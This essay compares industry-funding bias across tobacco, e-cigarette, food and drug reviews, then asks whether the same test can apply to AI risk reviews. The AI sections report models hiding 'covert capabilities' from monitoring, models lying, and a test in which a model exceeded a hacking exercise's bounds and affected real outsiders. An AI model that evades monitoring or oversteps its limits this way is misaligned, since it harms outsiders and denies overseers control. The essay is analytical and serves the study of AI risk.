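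If a fifth of the scientists in the field were sceptics, they could have produced 39 "not harmful" reviews out of 106 by each writing a little over twice as many reviews as each of their colleagues. A company could easily have made that difference by paying for reviews and symposium papers. Choosing sceptics and paying them to write more could therefore have produced the whole pattern without changing anyone's mind, although Sullivan's drafts show that at least one author did change his conclusion. To find out how much each of these contributed, a researcher would have to compare what tied authors published before and after their first payment.

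## The same test on e-cigarettes, soft drinks and medicines

Tobacco companies now also promote e-cigarettes, which heat a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into a vapour that the user inhales. Scientists without industry money disagree about e-cigarettes much more than they did about passive smoking. Supporters think smokers should switch to them because cigarettes are far worse. Opponents point to the unknown long-term effects and to the risk that young people who have never smoked will start vaping. If the pattern in the 1998 study depended on near-agreement among authors without industry ties, it should look different in reviews of e-cigarettes. Studies of soft drinks, meat and medicines differ from the 1998 study in other ways.

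### When authors without industry money are split

Hendlin, Vora and colleagues (2019), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Stance on Tobacco Harm Reduction*, examined articles on replacing cigarettes with tobacco or nicotine products that are supposed to be safer. They searched four databases for English-language articles in peer-reviewed journals from January 1992 to July 2016, screened 4,816 abstracts and kept 826 articles. About half were mainly about e-cigarettes.

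Letters, commentaries, editorials and other opinion pieces made up 61% of the 826 articles, and only 62 were reviews of any kind. Of these reviews, 25 supported harm reduction, 26 opposed it and 11 were neutral or mixed. Hendlin and colleagues do not break the reviews down by funder, so their study mainly tests whether funding is associated with an author's stated position.

The researchers listed 29 arguments for and against harm reduction and practised on sets of articles until their coding was more than 70% consistent. Two investigators then rated each article on a five-point scale, later reduced to "for", "neutral" and "against". A research assistant who had not seen the articles' content recorded the declared funding and industry jobs. The investigators who rated the articles may have known who paid for them, so the blinding was weaker than in 1998.

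Among articles with no declared industry support, 41.1% were for harm reduction, 48.6% were against and 10.4% were neutral. Support rose to 72% with pharmaceutical funding, 88% with tobacco funding and 95% with e-cigarette funding. Leaving out the neutral articles, Hendlin and colleagues calculated these odds ratios for a supportive stance:

| Source of funding | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
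| Tobacco industry | 59.4 | 10.1 to infinity |
| E-cigarette industry | 20.9 | 5.3 to 180.7 |
| Pharmaceutical industry | 2.18 | 1.3 to 3.7 |

The upper limit on the odds ratio is infinite when every article in a group reaches the same conclusion. If every tobacco-funded article in the regression supported harm reduction, the odds of support in that group were some number to zero, and no odds ratio is too large to fit the data. The lower limit is still finite, because a group only slightly more favourable than the rest would rarely be unanimous. But unanimity is puzzling here, since Hendlin and colleagues list one tobacco-funded article opposed to harm reduction in a table and show three in a figure. If the regression had included even one such article, the upper limit would have been finite.

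The ratio of probabilities is only about 2.1, against 7.0 for passive smoking in 1998, although the odds ratios of 59.4 and 88 look comparable. Even if every tobacco-funded article had been in favour, the ratio would have reached only 2.4, because 41.1% of the unfunded articles were also in favour.

### Why "bias" is harder to assert here

Authors without known industry ties wrote about a quarter of the passive smoking reviews that agreed with the industry. About two thirds of the articles that supported harm reduction (270 of 406) had no declared industry funding, so a reader who took such support as a sign of industry money would usually be wrong.

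There is also no agreed answer against which to judge the funded articles. If harm reduction is a good policy, the industry-funded articles were right more often than the unfunded ones. If it is a bad policy, about two fifths of the unfunded articles were also wrong, without industry money. Hendlin and colleagues conclude that industry funding "strongly influenced" the acceptance of harm reduction, which is a stronger claim than an association can support. They worked at a tobacco control centre at the University of California, San Francisco, and thank Stanton Glantz, a long-standing critic of the tobacco industry, for advice.

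Their data do show that industry-funded articles changed the apparent balance of opinion. Of all 826 articles, 49% supported harm reduction and 42% opposed it. Without the industry-funded articles, more opposed it than supported it. Barnes and Bero suspected the industry of flooding the passive smoking literature to similar effect.

The link between pharmaceutical ties and favourable conclusions about e-cigarettes is odd, because drug companies sell nicotine patches, gum and stop-smoking pills, which compete with e-cigarettes. Other studies found the same link. *Conflicts of interest in research on electronic cigarettes* (Martínez, Fu and colleagues, 2018) looked at 404 publications up to August 2014 and found favourable conclusions 2.23 times as common among those with conflicts of interest, most of which involved drug companies. *The fallacy of science is science* (Vidaña-Perez and colleagues,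 2022) analysed 697 articles on vaping from 2017 to 2020 and found an odds ratio for a favourable result of 2.87 when authors declared pharmaceutical ties and 29.95 when they declared tobacco ties.

Hendlin and colleagues assume that drug companies gain from harm reduction too. Alternatively, doctors who treat smokers may be more likely than other authors both to advise drug companies and to welcome anything that helps their patients quit, which would make their job a confounder.

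Support for harm reduction also varied with the first author's nationality in Hendlin and colleagues' sample, from 65% of articles with a British first author to 35% of those with an American one. The odds ratio is about 3.8, larger than the one for pharmaceutical funding, but their regression did not adjust for country. Vidaña-Perez and colleagues did adjust for country and still found a strong association with tobacco ties, though only 23 of their articles declared any.

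### Narrower questions about e-cigarettes

A stance on harm reduction combines several judgements, including how harmful e-cigarettes are compared with cigarettes and whether they lead young people to smoke. *A thematic analysis of tobacco industry responses to the Scottish Government's consultation* (2024) summarises how official and systematic reviews have stressed different ones. Public Health England, then a government agency, concluded in 2015 that e-cigarettes were around 95% less harmful than cigarettes. Hendlin and colleagues trace that widely cited figure to an expert panel whose work had tobacco and e-cigarette funding. A 2023 systematic review found that young people who had never smoked were about three times as likely to take up smoking if they used e-cigarettes. Another review found a similar link but could not establish whether e-cigarette use caused young people to start smoking.

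Authors without industry ties are hardly divided on the narrower question of whether laboratory studies of e-cigarettes find potential harm. Two assessors read blinded abstracts of 94 studies of e-cigarette liquid, vapour or their effects on cells. Potentially harmful effects or substances were found in 95.1% of studies by authors without a financial conflict, 39.4% of studies with any industry tie and 7.7% (one of 13) of those with tobacco ties. The odds ratio for finding no harm was 66.9 for any industry tie, with an interval from 8.1 to 552.9.

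These were original experiments, so authors with ties may have tested cleaner products or looked for different chemicals. A scientist can also find something harmful in the vapour and still recommend e-cigarettes to smokers, who would otherwise inhale cigarette smoke, so the 95.1% is consistent with the 41.1% who supported harm reduction.

Whether e-cigarettes help smokers quit is another narrow question, and trials can answer it. Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews of health care, regularly updates its review of these trials. For the January 2025 version of *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation*, the reviewers repeated their analyses without studies funded by tobacco or vaping companies, and their conclusions did not change.

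Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) compared 14 systematic reviews in an overview also called *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation*. None of the reviews declared industry funding, though one gave no funding information. In all 21 comparisons of nicotine e-cigarettes with another approach, the central estimate favoured e-cigarettes. In the eight reviews that compared them with nicotine replacement such as patches or gum, the estimated chance of quitting was 17% to 67% higher with e-cigarettes, although in three of the eight the results were also compatible with no difference. The evidence on serious harms was inconclusive.

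The agreement is weaker evidence than 14 independent reviews would provide, because the reviews shared many trials, one of which appeared in 11 of them, and Wu and colleagues belong to the team behind the Cochrane review. Six of Cochrane's reviewers had written studies that the review included, although they took no part in decisions about their own work. Still, reviewers without declared industry funding have reached a conclusion that suits the industry, and it holds when industry-funded studies are excluded. An author who reached the same conclusion in 2014 with tobacco funding had a conflict of interest and was probably right. Authors without such funding who disagreed at the time also had a fair argument, because there were few trials.

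Cochrane's check shows that the result does not depend on industry-funded trials. The check cannot show whether reviewers with industry ties would have described that result differently, because Cochrane's team takes no money from tobacco or vaping companies.

### Sugary drinks

Very few of the 1998 reviews were systematic, so stricter methods might have prevented the pattern. In *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias* (2013), Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues tested this on systematic reviews of whether sugary drinks cause weight gain. They found 17 reviews with 18 conclusions, because one review reached different conclusions for adults and children. Two researchers who did not know who had funded the reviews classified the conclusions and agreed on 93% of them.

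Five of the six conclusions by authors with food industry ties reported no positive association between sugary drinks and weight gain, compared with two of the other 12. The ratio of these probabilities is 5.0, with an interval from 1.29 to 19.34, and the odds ratio is 25. Adjusting for the year and the journal's standing made little difference. The conclusions evidently still differed by funding even though the reviews used systematic methods.

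Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues counted a conclusion of "insufficient evidence" as no positive association. They also quote each review's conclusion, so readers can see the effect of that choice. Of the five industry-linked reviews in this category, four called the evidence inconclusive or faulted the studies' methods, and one reported an association near zero. If undecided reviews had been counted separately, most of the difference would have been between authors who saw a risk and authors who doubted it, and hardly any would have denied it.

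The one industry-linked review that found an association with weight declared a tie to the Institute for Public Health and Water Research. Judging by its name, that institute had little reason to defend sugary drinks. The other five industry-linked reviews all reached conclusions that suited their funders, which is a reason to record what each funder stands to gain.

Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues concede that the authors without industry ties could have been the biased ones, but argue that later and better evidence, including the two largest trials in children, supports a link between sugary drinks and weight gain. That evidence gives them a better standard for judging reviews' conclusions than anyone has for harm reduction as a whole.

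### Funders who want opposite answers

Some funders of reviews on artificially sweetened drinks gain from favourable conclusions, and others gain from unfavourable ones. Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2016), in *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, collected 31 reviews of how these drinks affect weight. Sweetener companies or their associations funded four of the reviews, all favourable. Competitors in the sugar and water industries funded another four, all unfavourable. If funding and conclusions were unrelated, these eight reviews would split this way by chance only once in 70 times.

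Of the 23 reviews without industry funding, 15 were favourable, though Mandrioli and colleagues again counted "inconclusive" as favourable. Conclusions therefore matched the funder's interest. That makes it harder to attribute the pattern to a general difference between industry and university authors, but it doesn't show whether the companies changed authors' minds or chose authors who already agreed with them. Research on AI risk also has funders with opposed interests.

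Mandrioli and colleagues then traced the authors' personal ties to the food industry. They searched two databases of declared interests, the authors' other articles and CVs, and Google. Nine reviews had authors who disclosed ties, and the searches found undisclosed ties for 13 more. Of these 22 reviews, 18 were favourable. The original article reported that four of the nine other reviews were favourable, which Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2020) changed to one of nine in *Correction*. The published ratio of 7.4 was already based on the right number.

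Almost all of this association comes from the hidden ties. Six of the nine reviews with disclosed ties (67%) were favourable, as were 13 of the other 22 (59%), which include the reviews with hidden ties. Anyone relying on disclosures alone would have found a ratio of 1.1 and concluded that personal ties hardly mattered.

That is a strong argument for searching outside the articles, but the result needs checking. The searches found ties for 13 reviews, 12 of which were favourable, compared with only one of the nine reviews for which they found none. The same two assessors recorded the conclusions and the ties, and Mandrioli and colleagues do not report any blinding, so the searches may have been more thorough for favourable reviews.

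### Meat

*Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* (Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large application of the test. It covers 500 studies of meat and health from 2014 to 2023, including 83 systematic reviews and 63 other literature reviews. Conclusions favoured meat in 54 of the 78 studies with declared meat industry ties (69%), compared with 28 of the 323 without ties (9%). Ties were unclear in the other 99 studies, and 23% of those favoured meat.

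After adjustment for study design and quality, the odds ratio was 16.4, with an interval from 7.5 to 35.8. Teimouri and colleagues describe this as "16 times more likely", which treats an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities, the same mistake the *BMJ* made with the odds ratio of 88. The ratio of the raw percentages is 8. Teimouri and colleagues also don't give a separate estimate for reviews, so most of the evidence concerns original research.

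Unlike the soft drink researchers, they counted neutral and mixed conclusions separately. These made up 27% of studies both with and without ties. But 64% of the studies without ties were unfavourable to meat, compared with 4% of those with ties. Most studies with meat industry ties reached conclusions favourable to meat, whereas soft drink makers may have needed only doubt about the harms of sugary drinks.

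### Medicines

The association is weaker in medicine. Cochrane's *Financial conflicts of interests and results, conclusions, and quality of systematic reviews* (2019) pooled seven studies covering 411 systematic reviews of drugs and medical devices. Reviews with financial conflicts were 1.98 times as likely to favour the treatment (confidence interval 1.26 to 3.11). They also tended to use poorer methods.

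Cochrane found no such difference in the reviews' numerical results. In one study of 124 reviews, statistically favourable results were slightly less common among those with conflicts (ratio 0.84, confidence interval 0.62 to 1.14). The evidence is thin, but it suggests that authors with and without ties may calculate much the same effect and then describe it differently. Peter Lee's 1986 dispute with Peto and Doll over passive smoking was a disagreement of this kind.

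In *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020) found a weaker association for narrative (non-systematic) reviews, although we might expect a stronger one because these reviews leave more room for interpretation. Across four studies covering 457 narrative reviews, those with financial conflicts were 1.20 times as likely to recommend the drug or device, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.49. For editorials and other opinion pieces the ratio was 2.62, but the interval ran from 0.91 to 7.55.

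Confounding is a problem in most of this research. A drug company may fund reviews of its best products, and many of the studies compared reviews of different drugs or different patients, so a favourable conclusion may reflect a better drug rather than the funding. In the passive smoking study, every reviewer judged the same exposure.

Declarations are an uneven measure of ties here too. *Conflicts of interest and industry funding declared in systematic reviews* (2025) reports that, among 2019 reviews of treatments for six common conditions, half of Cochrane's and 16% of those in other journals had an author who declared a personal financial conflict. Some of that gap probably reflects stricter disclosure at Cochrane. If so, comparing reviews by declared ties puts the most candid authors in the group with ties.

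### How the effects compare

The table gives the share of articles whose conclusions suited the industry. The odds ratios for harm reduction, laboratory studies and meat come from regressions, and the others are unadjusted.

| Subject | With ties | Without ties | Ratio of probabilities | Odds ratio | Main difference from the 1998 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive smoking | 94% | 13% | 7.0 | 94 | |
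| Harm reduction, tobacco funding | 88% | 41% | 2.1 | 59.4 | Authors without ties are split; mostly opinion pieces |
| Harm reduction, e-cigarette funding | 95% | 41% | 2.3 | 20.9 | As above |
| Harm reduction, pharmaceutical funding | 72% | 41% | 1.7 | 2.18 | As above, and the funder's interest is unclear |
| No harm found in e-cigarette laboratory studies | 61% | 5% | 12 | 66.9 | Original experiments on different products |
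| Sugary drinks | 83% | 17% | 5.0 | 25 | All reviews are systematic |
| Artificially sweetened drinks, personal ties | 82% | 11% | 7.4 | 36 | Funders have opposed interests |
| Meat | 69% | 9% | 8.0 | 16.4 | Mostly original research; neutral conclusions kept separate |
| Drugs and devices, systematic reviews | – | – | 2.0 | – | Many different products |
| Drugs and devices, narrative reviews | about 72% | about 60% | 1.2 | – | Many different products, mostly judged favourably |

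The percentages in the last row are estimates. Nejstgaard and colleagues calculated that 8.3 narrative reviews with conflicts would contain, on average, one more recommendation than 8.3 without. Together with the ratio of 1.20, that implies about 60% of reviews without conflicts and 72% of those with them made a recommendation.

The ratios differ partly because of arithmetic. If 60% of authors without ties recommend a drug, the ratio cannot exceed 1.7, because at most 100% of authors with ties can recommend it. Subtracting the percentages avoids this ceiling and changes the order. The gap is 81 percentage points for passive smoking, 47 for tobacco funding and harm reduction, and 12 for narrative reviews of medicines. So disagreement among authors without ties makes the association with tobacco money look smaller than it is, but the association in medicine is weak by either measure.

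The comparison is impossible when no reviews are independent of the industry. *Addressing the commercial determinants of mental health* (2024), which surveyed reviews of measures against harmful products, judged all 35 of its tobacco reviews free of tobacco industry links, but none of its 14 gambling reviews completely independent of the gambling industry. Gambling operators had directly funded three of the gambling reviews, and five had money from organisations that receive some of the proceeds of gambling. Without a comparison group, nobody can calculate an odds ratio for gambling, however much the industry's money may have affected what the reviewers wrote.

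## What AI risk reviews conclude and whether it can be checked

An AI risk review is an article or report that surveys evidence or arguments about harm from AI and reaches an overall judgement. The gambling reviews lacked a comparison group. With AI risk reviews, the problem arises before any comparison, because it is often hard to say what they conclude. Anyone repeating the 1998 study would have to sort them into "harmful" and "not harmful", as the assessors did with reviews of passive smoking.

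### Trying to sort the reviews

An international group of 96 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) for governments. The report covers deliberate misuse such as cyberattacks, malfunctions such as biased decisions, and wider effects such as lost jobs. Some of the harm, such as AI-generated scams, was already happening, so an assessor would have to classify the report as "harmful". By that rule almost every review of AI would be "harmful", even one whose author thinks talk of catastrophe is nonsense. If the assessor asked only whether humans might lose control of AI, the report would fit neither category, because it describes experts as divided. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest chance but considered it serious enough to need attention.

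AI companies also review the risks of their own products. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assesses three dangers separately in its *Risk Report* (2026): misalignment (an AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend), the automation of research, and help with making chemical or biological weapons. It expresses likelihood with phrases like "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated", and rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low.

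A risk described as "low" can still be harmful, since a 1% chance of an accident that kills a million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk that misaligned actions would contribute to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". An assessor who coded that as "not harmful" would leave out the qualification that the risk is not fully negligible.

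Other authors give different answers for different times. evhub (2025), writing under a username, first addressed *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* to colleagues at Anthropic. The essay calls most current language models "pretty well aligned", but evhub was "very worried about alignment in the future". An assessor could put the essay in either category, depending on whether they considered current or future models.

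Some people give a probability instead of a verdict. In September 2026 a leading Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Most readers would call a 10% chance of extinction a grave danger, but someone who classifies reviews only by what the author thinks will probably happen could label that estimate "not harmful".

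That figure also can't be compared directly with METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a single month. A low rating for that month would not rule out a high chance of extinction later.

### How METR accepted a rating and rejected the case for it

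Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's August report on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. An assessor using two categories would code the review and the report the same way.

Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to get around the checks people use to evaluate and control them. Much of the rest of its argument depends on this claim. Anthropic had not seen severe misalignment, and if its models are bad at hiding it, that is evidence that there is none. Anthropic also cited its experience with earlier models, its training methods and its monitoring.

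Jurkovic and colleagues accepted the rating mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

If good training keeps the risk low, a more capable model trained in the same way may also be safe, but if the risk is low because the models have limited ability, it grows as they improve.

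METR's agreement is also weaker evidence than a second opinion usually is. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version included examples, left out of the public one, that made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders could not have reached that judgement. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

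The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) covered the review in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". Coding the review into one of two categories would record its agreement that risk is low but omit its doubts about the methodology.

METR (2026) had done something similar in May, when it examined Anthropic's February argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the rating but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It agreed because of two things that emerged later: the results of its own tests, and the absence of public reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field.

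METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) covers the August version of the same argument. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic gave three ratings, and METR accepted all three. A table like Barnes and Bero's would show "not harmful" three times for the company and three times for the outside reviewer. It would show no association between working for Anthropic and reaching a reassuring conclusion, even though METR found serious fault with two of the arguments and doubted an important part of the third.

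### Why the largest risks have no reference answer

Hirayama could compare the wives of smokers with the wives of non-smokers. If humans lost control of AI for good, it would happen once and affect everyone, leaving no unexposed group for comparison.

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, but this is only weak evidence against reviews that warn of one. Suppose one reviewer puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years at 10% and another puts it at 1%. The first has then given ten safe years a 90% chance, and the second 99%. If the ten years do pass safely, a reader who began with equal confidence in both should favour the second by only 52 to 48. Even this small shift is unjustified if governments read the first review and took precautions that prevented a catastrophe.

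Researchers can look for warning signs instead, such as models that deceive people or resist control. But Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have not agreed on how to test whether more capable AI systems would try to weaken or escape human control. Companies publish alignment test results, but they may have trained their models to do well on those tests.

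Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, also thinks companies' claims about risk are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that other scientists can form their own views.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. Publishing all of it might still not have settled whether METR's conclusions were right. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

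Passive smoking reviewers disagreed about how to weigh studies that anyone could find in a library, but even the people who have seen the most evidence on AI risk still don't know what conclusions it supports.

### The case for worry and the case for doubt

Nobody can identify biased AI risk reviews by checking which side was wrong, because there is no reference answer to check against. Both sides also have serious arguments.

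Those who think the large risks are serious point out that current models already do things their developers tried to prevent. Prospect magazine quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for his warnings about AI, as saying that researchers catch AIs telling lies that neither their instructions nor their training called for. More capable models may be harder to catch. Companies also use AI to develop better AI, which may or may not lead to a sudden jump in ability. Cotra thinks this uncertainty makes it hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead. If humans lost control, they might not get it back, so waiting for proof could be fatal.

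Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will transform the world so abruptly, a view they set out in *AI as Normal Technology*. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) developed a similar position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this ends in superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results can be checked and its performance on open-ended ones.

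Much of the disagreement is about how quickly gains in AI's abilities turn into power over the world. Kapoor and his co-authors' argument is strong for hospitals, courts and most businesses, which take years to reorganise around a new technology. It is weaker for the companies that build AI, because they can use a new model in their own research before anyone else has it. METR and Anthropic have looked for the danger inside these companies.

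Neither side thinks AI is harmless. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Coding their article as "not harmful" would put it in the same category as reviews that denied that passive smoking hurt anyone.

### Narrower questions that get answers

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave the model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

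That is 21% of the runs, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%. If a reviewer had written in early July that a model like this would always stay within the limits of a test, AISI's report of 4 August would have shown the claim to be wrong. Such a claim can therefore be checked, although the 21% does not apply to models on general release, which have safeguards.

People still disagreed about what such results meant. Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained about a letter the company sent to Congress and later walked back. In the letter, Anthropic blamed a "misconfiguration" instead of "misaligned goals" for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. On 14 August, Anthropic also rated misalignment risk as low without having reviewed the transcripts of AISI's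 test.

METR also quickly answered the question of whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research in key fields. Within about three months of Anthropic's February report, METR had enough evidence to accept, in its May review, that the model could not. Other questions of this kind include whether any model will pass a named test by a given date, and whether beginners do better at laboratory work with an AI's help, which a randomised trial can answer.

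Even a narrow factual question can be hard to answer. METR saw a private version of the risk report and a large amount of other unpublished data, but it could say only that it was plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

Answers to narrow questions are also weak evidence about the largest risks. Someone who correctly predicts test scores may be quite wrong about extinction. But readers have some reason to distrust a reviewer who has been wrong about several narrow questions, always in the same direction.

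### Models change faster than reviews

Scientists learned more about tobacco smoke between 1980 and 1995, but the smoke itself changed little. AI systems change along with the evidence about them, so the date of an AI risk review is a strong confounder.

Anthropic has changed its own rating of the risk from misalignment. Bowman and colleagues called the risk very low in October 2025, and Anthropic used the same words in February 2026. In August it raised the rating to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company was reviewing itself each time, so a change in who paid for the review cannot explain the new rating. Anthropic had also revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons since its previous report, so ratings from different reports may not be comparable.

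Publication dates could produce a false association between company ties and what reviews conclude. Suppose that 80% of reviews in 2025 call the risk of catastrophe low and only 40% do so in 2026, whoever writes them. If authors with company ties write most of their reviews in 2025 and other authors write most of theirs in 2026, the authors with ties will call the risk low more often.

| | Authors with ties: "low" | Other authors: "low" |
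|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 32 of 40 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| 2026 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Both years | 36 of 50 (72%) | 24 of 50 (48%) |

Ties make no difference within either year, but combining the years gives an odds ratio of 2.8. Barnes and Bero could adjust for the year of publication, and adjusting for it here would remove the false association.

For real AI reviews, a year is probably too long. Anthropic's August report covers models up to 15 July, and METR published its two reviews of that report on 20 October and 5 November. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". If the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, as Jurkovic and colleagues thought, the rating could be out of date before anyone finishes reviewing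 it.

Alignment and risk can both increase from one model to the next, because a more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that the model appeared to be "the best-aligned model" it had released, but that it sometimes took worrying actions.

Even a single report may have more than one version. In March, METR (2026) published two reviews of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, one of the version dated 11 February and one of a revised version that METR received on 3 March. An assessor would have to decide which version to code. The journal articles that Barnes and Bero assessed rarely posed this problem, because they stayed as printed.

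### Grading arguments and forecasts

The items on the 1998 quality scale, such as rules for including studies, would suit a review of published experiments on AI. They fit a company's risk report badly, because much of the report's evidence comes from the company's own tests, staff surveys, and reasoning about what could go wrong.

The faults that METR found in Anthropic's February report are a useful comparison. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used its model, but METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

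An assessor using the 1998 scale could easily have missed most of this. The scale did not cover how reviewers extracted their data, so the miscounted answer would not have lowered the score. The assessor would have needed to know the subject well to notice the missing scenario.

Conclusions that rest on a chain of reasoning are also harder to check. In its August report, Anthropic argues that it would probably stop most kinds of harm from misaligned models used inside the company. The argument has four steps: a misaligned model would probably try to cause harm more than once, many of its attempts would probably happen where Anthropic monitors it, Anthropic would probably detect at least one, and it would then probably prevent the harm.

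If "probably" means 80% at each step, all four steps hold 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). At 95% a step, they hold 81% of the time. These figures are minimums for the chance of stopping the harm, because Anthropic might stop it even when one step fails, for example by catching a model on its only attempt. But the argument's strength depends on what "probably" means, and no item on the 1998 scale covers that.

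Forecasts are harder still to grade. The usual test is to collect many forecasts and see whether events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Nobody can do this for a single forecast of extinction. An assessor can check whether the author defined the event, set a date and explained what would change the estimate. Anthropic's Mythos Preview report includes a section on observations that could change its assessment. These are good practices, but a forecaster can follow all of them and still be wrong by a factor of ten.

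Giving a report credit for admitting limitations can also mislead. In the August report, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. The report would earn credit for this on a checklist, but if the models do have those capabilities, much of the case for a low risk rating would no longer hold. To grade the report properly, assessors would have to judge how likely that is, and their answers would probably depend on how worried they already were about AI.

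## Who funds the authors of AI risk reviews

Even when an AI risk review has a clear conclusion, it may be hard to tell which conclusion the author's funder wanted. The tobacco study did not have this problem, because every cigarette company wanted the same answer. An AI company can gain from reassuring the public, from alarming it or from a reputation for caution. Some authors who take no company money depend on donors who worry about AI.

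### What AI companies gain from reassurance, alarm and caution

AI companies' most obvious interest is in reassuring lawmakers, who are less likely to require tests, audits or delays if they think the risks are small. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) cites a white paper in which OpenAI suggested that European regulators interpret their rules on high-risk AI narrowly for general-purpose systems. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports from US states, found that industry had disproportionate influence in the committees and that the reports hardly considered slowing or refusing AI. These papers are evidence that companies want lighter rules and that officials listen to them, but they don't show that companies have influenced any risk review.

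*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) cites press reports on leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult its policy and public relations teams before publishing on certain topics, including the effects of AI.

AI companies could also benefit from alarm about AI, and *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists several ways. Warnings that AI could end humanity make the technology look powerful, which attracts investors. They also give executives more influence over the rules, and let them call for regulation of future systems while avoiding it for the ones they sell now. Strict rules might even help a large company, which can afford a compliance department when a small rival can't. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes AI as especially prone to regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to dominate its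 own regulators, because the technology changes quickly and a few rich companies hold most of the information about it.

There is little evidence that companies raise the alarm for these reasons. Technology executives signed a well-known statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that many other people take part in that debate. Companies in most markets lobby for self-regulation whether or not anyone is talking about extinction, and such talk strengthens the case for regulating AI now. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that AI companies could capture a regulator, but notes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new ones to keep rivals out.

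A developer may also benefit if the public thinks that AI in general is dangerous but that the developer's own models are under control. Anthropic calls the misalignment risk from its own models low, while one of its leading researchers has warned that AI could kill everyone. Both may be honest opinions, but they show how an employee could write an alarming review of AI and a reassuring one of the company's products without either going against the employer's interests.

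A reputation for caution may help a company recruit staff, win customers and gain the trust of governments. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to be "publicly accountable" for its decisions. That statement is weak evidence by itself, but its main competitor, OpenAI, has since matched one of its commitments. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Companies would be unlikely to compete over caution if they saw no value in it. A company that wants this reputation may even benefit from a review that criticises it, because the criticism makes readers more likely to believe the favourable parts.

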